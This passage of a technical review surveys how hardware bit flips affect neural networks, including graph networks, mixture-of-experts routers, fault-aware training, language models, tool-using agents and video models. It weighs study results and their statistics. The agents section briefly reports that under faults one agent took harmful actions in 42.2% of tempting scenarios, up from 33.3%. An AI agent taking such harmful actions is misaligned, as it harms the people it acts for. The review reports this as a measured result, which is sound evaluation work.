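There is little direct evidence on which effect is stronger. According to *Hessian-aware Training for Enhancing DNNs Resilience to Parameter Corruptions* (2025), convolutional layers with skip connections tend to have flatter loss surfaces, so small changes to their weights barely increase the network's error. This gives them some resilience to bit flips. But most of the harmful flips in that study hit the highest exponent bit, and flatness around the trained weights is weak evidence about what happens when a weight changes to 10³⁶. In Hong and colleagues'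 FP32 tests, ResNet-50, which has skip connections, had a slightly larger share of vulnerable parameters than VGG16, which has none.

For smaller errors, Huang, Xue and colleagues found a roughly constant relative error in both VGGNet-11 and ResNet-18, so skip connections made no obvious difference here either. *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in the Continuous Limit* (2019) presents a mathematical theory that does not cover skip connections. The paper suggests that a similar result would hold for networks that have them but does not test this. The clearest experiment would be to train the same network with and without skip connections, although very deep networks are hard to train without them.

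### One flip at a time in three language models

The single-flip experiments of Huang and colleagues also show where flips do the most harm in Phi-3.5-mini, DeepSeek-7B and Gemma-7B. The team used 13 tasks, with seven testing reasoning and two each testing multilingual ability, mathematics and programming. For each question, they flipped a bit at a random place in a random block and repeated this ten times. They had the models always choose the most probable next token, instead of drawing one at random, so that runs were comparable.

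The next table shows the drop in accuracy from one bit flip, in percentage points, averaged over the three models and calculated from the team's results for each task.

| When the bit flipped | Multiple choice, computation fault | Multiple choice, memory fault | Longer answers, computation fault | Longer answers, memory fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| While reading the prompt | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
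| At the first token of the answer | 2.5 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| At a later token | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

Flips at later tokens hardly affect multiple-choice scores because the first token already contains the answer. In longer answers, early flips do more harm than late ones. When Huang and colleagues tested positions throughout the answer to one mathematics problem, flips at most positions had almost no effect, but flips at two positions lowered accuracy by up to 10%. They suspect that these two positions hold tokens on which the rest of the reasoning depends, such as a number in a calculation.

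The team compared blocks by injecting computation faults at the first token while keeping the layer type and bit position fixed. Phi normally answers 85.2% of the ARC science questions correctly. Its accuracy fell to between 81.3% and 82.2% with a fault in one of its first 29 blocks, and to between 80.2% and 80.4% with a fault in one of the last three. The other models also did worst when the fault was in one of the last three or four blocks.

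Huang and colleagues conclude that a transformer's later blocks correct errors from earlier ones. The correction is modest in Phi, where a fault in an early block still caused a drop of three to four percentage points, compared with about five for a fault in one of the last three blocks.

### The layer that narrows the representation

Within the last block, the most fragile layer was the last one in the feed-forward part. The feed-forward part widens a token's vector and then narrows it again. In Phi, the widening layer turns 3,072 numbers into 16,384. The model applies an activation function to one half of these and multiplies the result by the other half, and the narrowing layer turns the resulting 8,192 numbers back into 3,072.

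The table shows accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, after a computation fault at the first token.

| Model | No fault | Fault anywhere in the model | Fault in the narrowing layer of the last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 84.0% | 79.4% | 76.8% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 82.1% | 77.8% | 72.1% |
| Gemma-7B | 85.0% | 81.3% | 74.6% |

Faults in the widening layer did the least harm. The normalisation layers and the layer that prepares the inputs to attention fell in between. Huang and colleagues argue that this pattern comes from the layers' dimensions, because a widening layer averages out an error by spreading it over more numbers, while a narrowing layer concentrates it.

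The way they injected the faults makes this explanation doubtful. They changed a number just after a layer had calculated it, so that layer's own widening or narrowing could not affect the error. If the explanation were right, the narrowing layer would concentrate errors in the widening layer's output, which pass through it, but not errors in its own output. Faults after the widening layer should therefore be more harmful than faults after the narrowing layer, but they were the least harmful.

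An explanation based on what follows each layer fits the results better. An error in the widening layer's output passes through an activation function and a multiplication, either of which may shrink it. It is also one wrong number among 16,384, compared with one among 3,072 for the narrowing layer. An error in the narrowing layer's output goes directly into the running vector, and in the last block only the final normalisation and the choice of token come after it.

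The output layer of attention is the other fragile layer in *ReaLM*. Like the narrowing layer, it adds its results directly to the running vector, but it leaves the number of channels unchanged in the two models tested there.

Huang and colleagues found similar evidence when they tested a protection method that checks the arithmetic only in layers that narrow the vector or keep its size. In Phi, these are the narrowing layer and the attention output layer. The checks covered 31% to 32% of the multiplication work in the three models and prevented 80% to 90% of the accuracy loss from faults. The team chose these layers for their dimensions, but in Phi they are also the only two linear layers in each block that write to the running vector, so the result supports both explanations equally well.

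### Early layers and late layers

*ReaLM* reports that earlier layers are slightly more vulnerable, whereas Huang and colleagues found the last blocks most fragile. The two teams injected faults at different stages of processing. In the *ReaLM* tests, errors hit all parts of one block while OPT-1.3B or Llama-2-7B processed the whole prompt. An error in an early block can then spread to many tokens through attention and continue through all the later blocks. Huang and colleagues' faults hit only the processing of the last prompt token, when the model had already stored correct results for the earlier tokens that later blocks could still use.

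*ReaLM* also used INT8 arithmetic and injected errors at a set rate instead of flipping a single bit. Either difference could have contributed. Chai and colleagues also found that the first layer of the larger Llama 3.2 passed on almost 30% of its errors, so late layers are not always the weak point.

Position may matter less than what a particular layer does. The KV cache stores the results that attention reads for earlier tokens. Huang and colleagues flipped bits in this cache and found it more robust than the weights, with average accuracy losses of 0.23 to 0.78 percentage points on ARC. But when they compared layers in Phi, accuracy was 82.5% with a flip in layer 8 and 73.3% with a flip in layer 9. Both figures are well below Phi's 84.2% average for cache flips, so the layer comparison probably used different settings or fewer questions, and part of the gap between the layers may be chance.

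### Graph networks

Graph neural networks show the largest difference between early and late layers. They work on data made of nodes and links, such as papers and the citations between them. Each layer updates a node by combining its numbers with those of its neighbours. In *PyGFI*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2022) flipped random bits in four types of these networks (GCN, GAT, Chebyshev and SGC). The networks sorted scientific papers by subject in the Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed collections.

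In the three types that have two layers, the first layer lost accuracy at error rates orders of magnitude lower than the second. The first layer's larger number of weights could account for most of this difference. In a GCN, the first layer has one row of weights for each input feature, and the second has one column for each subject. Cora has 1,433 features and seven subjects, so the first layer is about 205 times as large as the second. The ratio is 167 for Pubmed and 617 for Citeseer. If both layers had the same share of critical bits, the critical-bit model would predict that their tolerable error rates differ by two to almost three orders of magnitude.

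Whole networks also differed widely in error tolerance. On Pubmed, SGC showed no notable loss of accuracy at an error rate of 10⁻⁴, while GAT and Chebyshev began to lose accuracy at 10⁻⁶. Size explains only part of this gap.

| Network on Pubmed | Weights | Error rate where accuracy begins to drop |
|---|---|---|
| SGC | 1,500 | above 10⁻⁴ |
| GCN | 8,000 | 10⁻⁵ |
| Chebyshev | 16,000 | 10⁻⁶ |
| GAT | 33,000 | 10⁻⁶ |

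GAT has 22 times as many weights as SGC, but its tolerable error rate is at least 100 times lower. One possible reason is that a flip in the highest exponent bit shrinks weights of 2 or more, and some of SGC's weights are as large as 8.3, while all of GAT's are below 1. Chance may also have played a part, because Wang, Lin and colleagues ran each setting only ten times. At a rate of 10⁻⁴, SGC's highest exponent bits would average 0.15 flips per run, so there was a 22% chance that none flipped in any of the ten runs.

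Graph networks tolerated errors in activations better than errors in weights. A corrupted weight affects every node, while a corrupted activation affects only its own node and that node's neighbours in the next layer.

### How a mixture of experts chooses

In a mixture-of-experts model, each feed-forward block is replaced by several smaller networks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (2026) sets out the usual calculation. The router multiplies the token's vector h by a weight matrix W to get one score per expert:

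z = hᵀW

It keeps the k highest scores and turns them into shares g that add up to 1. The output is the weighted sum of the chosen experts' results:

y = g₁E₁(h) + g₂E₂(h) + …

Some models also have shared experts that process every token. A dense model, by contrast, uses all its weights for every token.

The two studies that tested whether mixture-of-experts models tolerate memory faults better than dense models produced conflicting results. Mixture-of-experts models might be more tolerant because a flip in an expert's weights does not affect tokens that the router sends elsewhere.

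### Two studies with different answers

Huang and colleagues compared Phi-3.5-MoE with the dense Phi-3.5-mini. The table shows the loss in percentage points from one flip.

| Test and moment of the flip | Dense, computation | Mixture, computation | Dense, memory | Mixture, memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, reading the prompt | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| ARC, first token | 3.4 | 2.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
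| BoolQ, reading the prompt | 1.3 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| BoolQ, first token | 4.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The mixture-of-experts model lost less from memory faults in all four cases, while the results for computation faults were mixed. Huang and colleagues explain that only 20% to 30% of the experts were active in these tests, so many memory flips hit weights that the model did not use. Inactive experts don't protect against computation faults, which always hit a calculation that is under way.

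Sun and colleagues compared a mixture of eight Llama 3.2 models with the dense Llama-3.2-3B. Under faults, the mixture did slightly worse than the dense model on the multiple-choice tests MMLU and ARC, but better at translation and at answering questions about a text.

They attribute the multiple-choice result to how an error spreads. The router picks two of eight experts for each token, so about a quarter of the tokens pass through a faulty expert. Later layers carry the error to the other tokens, where it can change which experts the routers choose. In a longer answer, new tokens often bypass the faulty expert and rely on earlier stored results.

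The spread alone cannot make a mixture worse than a dense model, because every token in a dense model passes through the faulty weight. The extra harm would have to come from tokens being routed to different experts. Sun and colleagues could test this by forcing the routers to select the same experts as in a fault-free run. If the explanation is right, the mixture's disadvantage should disappear.

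The studies used very different models and faults.

| | Huang and colleagues | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture | Phi-3.5-MoE, 41.9 billion weights | Llama-3.2-8X3B, 18.4 billion weights |
| Dense model | Phi-3.5-mini, 3.8 billion weights | Llama-3.2-3B |
| Memory fault | one flip | two flips in the same weight |
| Number format | FP16 | probably BF16 |
| Multiple choice | mixture loses less | mixture loses slightly more |

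When Huang and colleagues flipped two bits in the same weight of the dense Phi, its average accuracy over all 13 tasks fell from 65.5% to 61.9%, compared with 64.0% after one flip. An exponent flip produces far larger values in BF16 than in FP16. An error of that size in a single expert may disturb the whole model, even if only a quarter of the tokens use that expert.

The mixture that Sun and colleagues tested is also unusual. According to dev.co's *Llama-3.2-8X3B-MOE-Dark-Champion-Instruct-uncensored-abliterated-18.4B-GGUF*, its maker combined eight existing Llama 3.2 models with a merging tool. Its router may therefore choose less reliably than one trained with its experts, and small errors might change its choices more easily. Phi-3.5-MoE is closer to the mixtures in wide use, but it matches its dense counterpart less closely, since the two differ in size and normal accuracy. Testing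 both pairs of models with both kinds of fault would show which difference matters.

Both studies injected one fault per run, which favours large models. Phi-3.5-MoE has 11 times as many weights as the dense Phi-3.5-mini, so at the same bit error rate it receives 11 times as many flips. Its average loss per memory fault in the four cases above was about 60% of the dense model's. If the losses add up, its total loss would be about seven times the dense model's.

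### Faults in the router

A flip in the router can send tokens to the wrong experts. Suppose four experts have scores of 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.2, and the router picks the top two, giving them shares of 62% and 38%. A flip in FP16 then turns one of the fourth expert's router weights from 0.01 into 655. If the activation it multiplies is 0.5, the fourth expert's score rises to about 328, and it receives a share of almost 100%. If the activation is −0.5, the score falls far below zero, and nothing changes for this token because the router would not have picked that expert anyway.

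A routing error can be hard to detect. The wrongly chosen expert works correctly and produces values of ordinary size, so limits on extreme activations after the router would not catch the error.

Sun and colleagues flipped two bits in router weights while their mixture-of-experts model translated text. The choice of experts changed in 78.6% of runs, and in 47.4% of those runs at least one token of the translation changed. On average, two measures of translation quality fell by 2.1% and 1.8%. Both drops are smaller than the average loss of 2.28% across all their experiments, most of which did not involve routers. Huang and colleagues also describe the router as highly sensitive and say that one error there can cause severe degradation, but they give no figures.

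The damage may be greater in other mixture-of-experts models. All eight experts in Sun and colleagues' model are versions of the same small Llama, so one may be able to substitute for another. Experts that learned different roles during training would be less interchangeable.

Random flips seldom hit a router, because it holds less than 0.1% of the weights in Phi-3.5-MoE. At an error rate of one in a billion, about 670 weight bits would flip in that model on average, fewer than one of them in a router.

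## Datasets, training and tasks

Two networks with the same design can differ in how well they tolerate bit flips because training gives them different weights. The task also matters, since a bit flip that changes a network's scores causes no error if the right answer still has the highest score.

### The gap between the top answer and the runner-up

A classifier gives every class a score and picks the class with the highest one. *MCEL* (Yayla and Kumar, 2026) defines the margin as the difference between the two highest scores. An error changes the answer only if it is large enough to close this gap.

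Suppose a network scores two photographs of cats, and a bit flip raises the score for "dog" by 2 in both.

| Photograph | Cat | Dog | Margin | Dog after the flip | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 9 | 3 | 6 | 5 | cat |
| Blurred | 5 | 4 | 1 | 6 | dog |

An error that doesn't change how a network classifies a clear photograph can make it misclassify a blurred one. A dataset with many blurred or similar-looking pictures can therefore make a network look fragile.

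How well a margin protects against bit flips depends on its size relative to the errors they cause. Multiplying every weight in the last layer by ten would multiply both the margins and the errors that reach the scores by ten. No realistic margin helps against an error of 10³⁶, so margins matter most in integer and fixed-point networks, where errors stay moderate.

### More classes and the guessing floor

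With more classes, there are more wrong answers that a bit flip could make score higher than the right one. If each wrong class had an independent 0.1% chance of scoring higher, the network would still choose the right answer 99% of the time with 10 classes, 91% with 100 and 37% with 1,000. In practice, wrong classes are not all equally likely to outscore the right one, so this calculation exaggerates the effect.

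The number of classes also determines how accurate a ruined network can still be by guessing. In *Mitigating multiple single-event upsets during deep neural network inference using fault-aware training* (2025), the accuracy of two image classifiers levelled off at 10% as faults accumulated, because both chose among ten classes. In *SANAI* (2026), Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues flipped 500 chosen bits in INT8 versions of ResNet-18. Accuracy fell to the level of guessing on all three datasets: 10.1% on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in 10 categories), 1.2% on CIFAR-100 (100 categories) and 0.0% on ImageNet (1,000 categories).

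This floor affects how much accuracy a network loses on average. Suppose a network normally gets 90% right, and bit flips reduce it to guessing in one run out of ten. Its average accuracy falls by 4 percentage points if there are two possible answers, by 8 if there are ten, and by 9 if there are 1,000.

### One architecture on two datasets

Few studies keep the architecture fixed and change only the dataset. Yayla and Kumar used four datasets, but a different network for each. The closest comparison comes from the unprotected networks that Rahaman and colleagues used as a baseline for their protection method. The table shows the accuracy of ResNet-18 with INT8 weights.

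| Bit error rate | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.1% | 76.1% |
| 1% | 87.5% | 0.2% |
| 3% | 52.5% | 0.0% |
| 6% | 20.4% | 0.0% |
| 12% | 10.0% | 0.0% |

At an error rate of 1%, the network still had 87.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 but was close to guessing on ImageNet. The higher accuracy expected from guessing on CIFAR-10 cannot explain this difference, because it is only 10%.

The comparison is imperfect. Rahaman and colleagues' standard set-up puts errors only in the layers their method protects, the most fragile ones, which hold about 10% of the weights. They chose these layers separately for each dataset. The ImageNet version also needs 1,000 outputs instead of ten, which adds about half a million weights to the last layer. The test does not show how far apart the two tolerable error rates are, because 1% was the lowest rate used.

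The effect of exponent flips seems to depend much less on the dataset. In Hong and colleagues' FP32 tests, the share of vulnerable parameters was the same in the small-photograph and ImageNet versions of AlexNet, and differed by only about four percentage points between the two versions of VGG16. The small and full versions differ in design, but the similar shares make sense if an exponent flip usually causes a change larger than any margin.

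### Training with weight limits and random flips

Training can greatly change a network's tolerance to bit flips, even if the architecture stays the same. An early example is random bit error training, which *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators* introduced in 2020. At each training step, the method flips random bits in a copy of the weights and adjusts the network to do well both with and without the flips.

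In *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness*, Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2021) combined this with weight clipping, which keeps every weight within a fixed range during training. They tested an 8-bit network with 5.5 million weights on CIFAR-10. A bit error rate of 1% flips about 440,000 of its bits. The table shows the share of images the network misclassified.

| Training | No flips | 1% of bits flipped |
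|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.3% | 32.1% |
| Weights between −0.15 and 0.15 | 4.4% | 13.1% |
| Weights between −0.05 and 0.05 | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Weights between −0.025 and 0.025 | 7.1% | 8.2% |
| Separate limit for each layer, plus random flips | 4.6% | 6.4% |

Smaller weights do not help by themselves, because the INT8 step size shrinks with the largest weight and an error stays just as large relative to the weights. Stutz and colleagues attribute the benefit of limiting the weights to its effect on training. The usual cross-entropy objective rewards large gaps between the right class and the others. If no single weight can be large, the network has to produce those gaps by using many weights together, which makes each one matter less.

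They tested this explanation with label smoothing, which trains the network to give the right class a probability of 90% instead of 100%, so smaller gaps are enough. With weights limited to 0.15, label smoothing raised the error at the 1% rate from 13.1% to 29.4%, almost back to the level of standard training.

The standard network misclassified 5.5% of images at a bit error rate of 0.1% and 11.3% at 0.5%. The best network in the table misclassified 7.0% at 1.5%. If 7% wrong answers are acceptable, training raised the tolerable bit error rate moderately, by a factor of between 3 and 15.

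The flips used in training have to be random. When Stutz and colleagues trained a network on one fixed pattern of bit errors at a rate of 2.5%, it misclassified 7.9% of images with that pattern. With only a subset of those errors, at a rate of 1%, it misclassified 14.1%, so it had come to depend on particular bits being flipped. Networks trained on random flips also tolerated error patterns measured on real chips. On one chip with 2.75% of its bits wrong, the best network misclassified 7.6% of images.

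### Training for a wider margin

Yayla and Kumar tried to get the same benefit without flipping any bits during training. They subtract a fixed amount m from the right class's score before calculating the training loss:

loss = −log( e^(s − m) / (e^(s − m) + sum of e^(score) over the other classes) )

Here s is the score of the right class. To reach the same loss as before, the network has to increase the right class's lead over the other classes by m. Yayla and Kumar also confine all scores to the range from −100 to 100 during training, so m is a known share of that range.

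The largest reported gain was on pictures of clothing, where accuracy with 4-bit weights and 1% of the bits flipped was 15.3 percentage points higher than after standard training. Beyond a certain value of m, tolerance stopped improving and accuracy without flips often fell.

Tolerance falls when label smoothing shrinks the margins and rises when this method widens them. The two experiments are good evidence that margins affect tolerance in integer networks, though both methods also change the weights in other ways.

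Margins inside the network may matter less. In *Bit Error Tolerance Metrics for Binarized Neural Networks*, Pfahler and Yayla (2021) linked tolerance in one-bit networks to how far each neuron's sum lies from the threshold at which its output switches. But according to Yayla and Kumar, attempts to train for this distance directly did not work, because a switched neuron does harm only if the change reaches the network's output.

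### Language models trained with faults

McCourt, Fiete and Chuang (2026), in *Fault-tolerant foundation models*, trained thousands of language models with up to about a billion weights, some with simulated hardware faults and some without. They assume a chip that detects its own arithmetic errors and drops the affected products, so each fault, instead of flipping a bit, sets a block of four weights to zero for one calculation. Such a fault is much milder than an exponent flip.

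The models trained without faults degraded quickly. At high enough fault rates, more training data made them worse. Two models with the same architecture and size could therefore differ in tolerance because one was trained on more data. McCourt and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that super weights may be involved, since earlier work found that the number of super weights grows during training.

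Faults made these models' predictions less certain by moving the probabilities of the most likely next tokens closer together. They also changed which tokens ranked as more likely, which rescaling the scores cannot correct. Models trained with faults lost almost no performance until the fault rate exceeded the one used in training.

Training a model to tolerate faults reduces its effective size. McCourt and colleagues measure this by finding the size η of a normal, fault-free model that predicts text as well as a fault-trained model with N weights. The ratio η/N is the share of the model that remains useful. In their fitted curves, this share first falls as models grow and then rises. They conjecture that it stays above zero for models of any size if the fault rate is low enough, but they tested only models far smaller than commercial ones. Fault-trained models also need more training data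 to reach the same quality.

### Adversarial training and pruning

Adversarial training, which teaches a network to classify images that someone has altered slightly to fool it, does not necessarily make the network more tolerant of faulty weights. In *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, Dangarikar and Merkel (2026) trained a small digit-recognition network this way and then set growing shares of its weights to zero. It began to lose accuracy at lower fault rates than a normally trained network, and the gap became clear once more than 20% of the weights were faulty.

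The adversarially trained network was also pruned, with between 20% and 80% of its weights removed, and retrained each time. When 40% of the remaining weights were set to zero, average accuracy was 70% for the unpruned network, 94% after 40% pruning and 72% after 80% pruning. These averages come from only five runs each, and the unpruned network's standard deviation was 31 percentage points, so the differences may be due to chance. The fault rates are also percentages of the weights left after pruning, so at the same rate, the network with 80% of its weights removed has only a fifth as many faults as the unpruned one.

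Setting a weight to zero resembles a harmless exponent flip from 1 to 0, so the results show little about flips that make weights enormous.

### Thirteen million faults in language models

The broadest evidence on tasks comes from Sun and colleagues, who injected more than 13 million faults, one per run. They used five multiple-choice tests and four tasks in which the model writes its answer: school mathematics (GSM8K), translation, summarising and answering questions about a text.

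The average loss was 2.28%, or 1.65% on multiple choice and 3.2% on written answers. The average loss was largest on GSM8K, at 3.85%, and the average change on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test about common misconceptions, was 0.04%. The largest single loss, 13.09%, occurred when Qwen2.5-7B solved GSM8K problems with two flipped bits in one weight.

Sun and colleagues attribute the gap between multiple-choice and written-answer tasks to how the tests work. In multiple choice, a fault can shift the scores of the options without changing which one is highest. In a written answer, each wrong token becomes part of the input for the next, so an early error in a calculation can make the final result wrong.

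Guessing probably contributes as well. A model that normally scores 70% on a four-option test still gets 25% by chance after a total collapse, so it loses 64% of its score. On GSM8K it would lose nearly everything. Even if faults ruined the model equally often in both tests, the measured loss on multiple choice would be about a third smaller.

Accuracy also gives little information about what went wrong. Sun and colleagues divided the wrong GSM8K answers into distorted ones, which contain repeated or meaningless tokens, and subtly wrong ones, which read normally. Memory faults distorted 13.28% of the outputs, and computation faults only about 1%. Subtly wrong answers outnumbered distorted ones in every case except Qwen2.5-7B with memory faults. However, their definition of a corrupted answer seems to include questions that the model gets wrong even without a fault, which would inflate the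 subtly wrong group.

The share of distorted outputs and Qwen's 13.09% loss are both close to 12.5%, the chance that a double flip hits the highest exponent bit, so this bit may account for most of the damage. Sun and colleagues also found that the two highest bits caused most distorted outputs and fraction bits caused none.

### How training and prompting affect language models

Sun and colleagues' three general-purpose models have similar architectures and sizes but come from different developers. Averaged over all tasks and fault types, Qwen2.5-7B lost 2.08%, Llama-3.1-8B 1.92% and Falcon3-7B 1.00%. They suggest that Falcon did best because its weights and activations cover a wider range, so a flip takes them less far from normal values. They compared these ranges in only one layer and did not test the idea. Fault tolerance showed no clear trend with size across five Qwen2.5 models with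 1.5 to 32 billion weights, perhaps because the models share much of their training data and methods.

Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further for a particular purpose, allows a cleaner comparison because the architecture stays the same. A version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned to summarise text lost less quality from memory faults than the original did on the same task. Sun and colleagues think this training improved the model's handling of sentence structure. A larger margin on summarisation could explain the result equally well, and one pair of models is little evidence for a general rule.

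Prompting also affects how well a model tolerates faults. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B and Falcon3-7B lost less of their score when they reasoned step by step than when prompted to give only the final number. With reasoning, computation faults caused almost no loss, and models with memory faults kept about 90% of their normal score. A model that reasons can correct a wrong step before it answers. The test somewhat favours reasoning, because the computation faults never hit the final answer.

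Beam search can also help because it keeps several candidate answers and picks the most probable one overall, so the model can drop a candidate with a corrupted token. With computation faults, it clearly outperformed the usual method of choosing one token at a time in the two fine-tuned models, but the benefit in the others was within the margin of error. Keeping two candidates worked about as well as keeping six.

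### Agents that can try again

An agent is a language model that uses software tools over many steps, so it can sometimes correct its own mistakes. Rubey and colleagues ran agents 6,814 times, including more than 4,300 runs with two flipped bits in one weight. The tasks covered smart-home commands, office-style work with tools, and scenarios that tempt the agent to do harm.

Outputs on the AgentDojo tool tasks were checked for two kinds of error: malformed tool calls, which the software cannot carry out as written, and token storms, in which the model repeats one token until it reaches its length limit.

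| AgentDojo | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.8-27B | Granite4.1-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed calls, with faults | 11.0% | 61.4% | 2.3% |
| Recovery from malformed calls | 24.4% | 25.9% | 3.3% |
| Token storms, with faults | 11.3% | 1.3% | 4.8% |
| Tasks completed, no faults | 56.0% | 51.0% | 32.0% |
| Tasks completed, with faults | 52.3% | 57.0% | 28.4% |

Agents recovered from some malformed calls by checking whether the intended change had happened or by comparing the call with the tool's instructions. They never recovered from a token storm, because the test ends a run when the model produces no valid action.

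Most of Qwen3.8-27B's malformed calls were probably its normal behaviour. The model completed more tasks with faults than without, which would be very odd if the faults had broken 61% of its calls, and most double flips miss the highest exponent bit and do little harm. Rubey and colleagues do not report how often the models make malformed calls without faults, so the huge difference in malformed calls between models may not reflect fault tolerance.

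Rubey and colleagues also describe the 61.4% inconsistently, as a share of runs in one place and a share of tool calls in another. It is more likely a share of calls. If it were a share of runs, at most 54.5% of all runs could have succeeded, even if every run without a malformed call did, which is below the 57.0% they report.

Token storms are more likely to be a real effect of the faults. In Qwen3.6-27B, faults raised the average output across all three sets of tasks by 38%, and runs with token storms accounted for 96% of the increase. Its token storm rate of 11.3% is also close to the 12.5% chance of hitting the highest exponent bit. Qwen3.8-27B had far fewer storms, although it is the same size and comes from the same developer. But even this comparison is provisional without fault-free rates for all three models.

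In scenarios that tempt the agent to do harm, the share of harmful actions rose from 33.3% to 42.2% in Qwen3.6-27B but fell slightly in the other two models. Rubey and colleagues call for stricter statistics to separate the effects of faults from normal variation between runs.

### Text-to-video models

A text-to-video model starts from random noise and removes it in many steps, using the same weights each time, so a corrupted weight affects every step. In *On the Resilience of Text-to-Video Diffusion Models to Hardware Faults*, Coalson, Aahad and colleagues (2026) injected more than 300,000 faults into OpenSora, CogVideoX-2B and Latte, one fault per video.

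The overall score fell by 0.3% to 3.7%, and the three models differed by about one percentage point. Two-bit memory faults did 2.4 to 8.6 times as much damage as single-bit computation faults. Scores for whether the video matched the prompt fell by up to 8.8%, while scores for visual quality fell by at most 2.5%.

These small losses in score understate how much some videos changed. Coalson and colleagues manually inspected 300 of the videos and found that 28% of those with memory faults and 7% of those with computation faults had clearly changed or were badly distorted. One fault added a tree to the scene, and another turned the whole video into static. The overall score weights visual quality four times as heavily as matching the prompt, so a good-looking video that doesn't match the prompt loses little. The pixel-by-pixel scores that made text-to-image models look fragile have the opposite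 bias because they penalise any change.

The number format mattered more than the choice of model. In CogVideoX-2B, memory faults lowered the overall score by 3.1% in BF16, 1.8% in FP32 and 1.2% in FP16. Sun and colleagues also found BF16 the most fragile and FP16 the most robust of the three in Qwen2.5-7B, while 4-bit and 8-bit integer versions of that model kept nearly all of their accuracy. BF16 may again do worse than FP32 mostly because a flip is more likely to hit the highest exponent bit in a shorter format.
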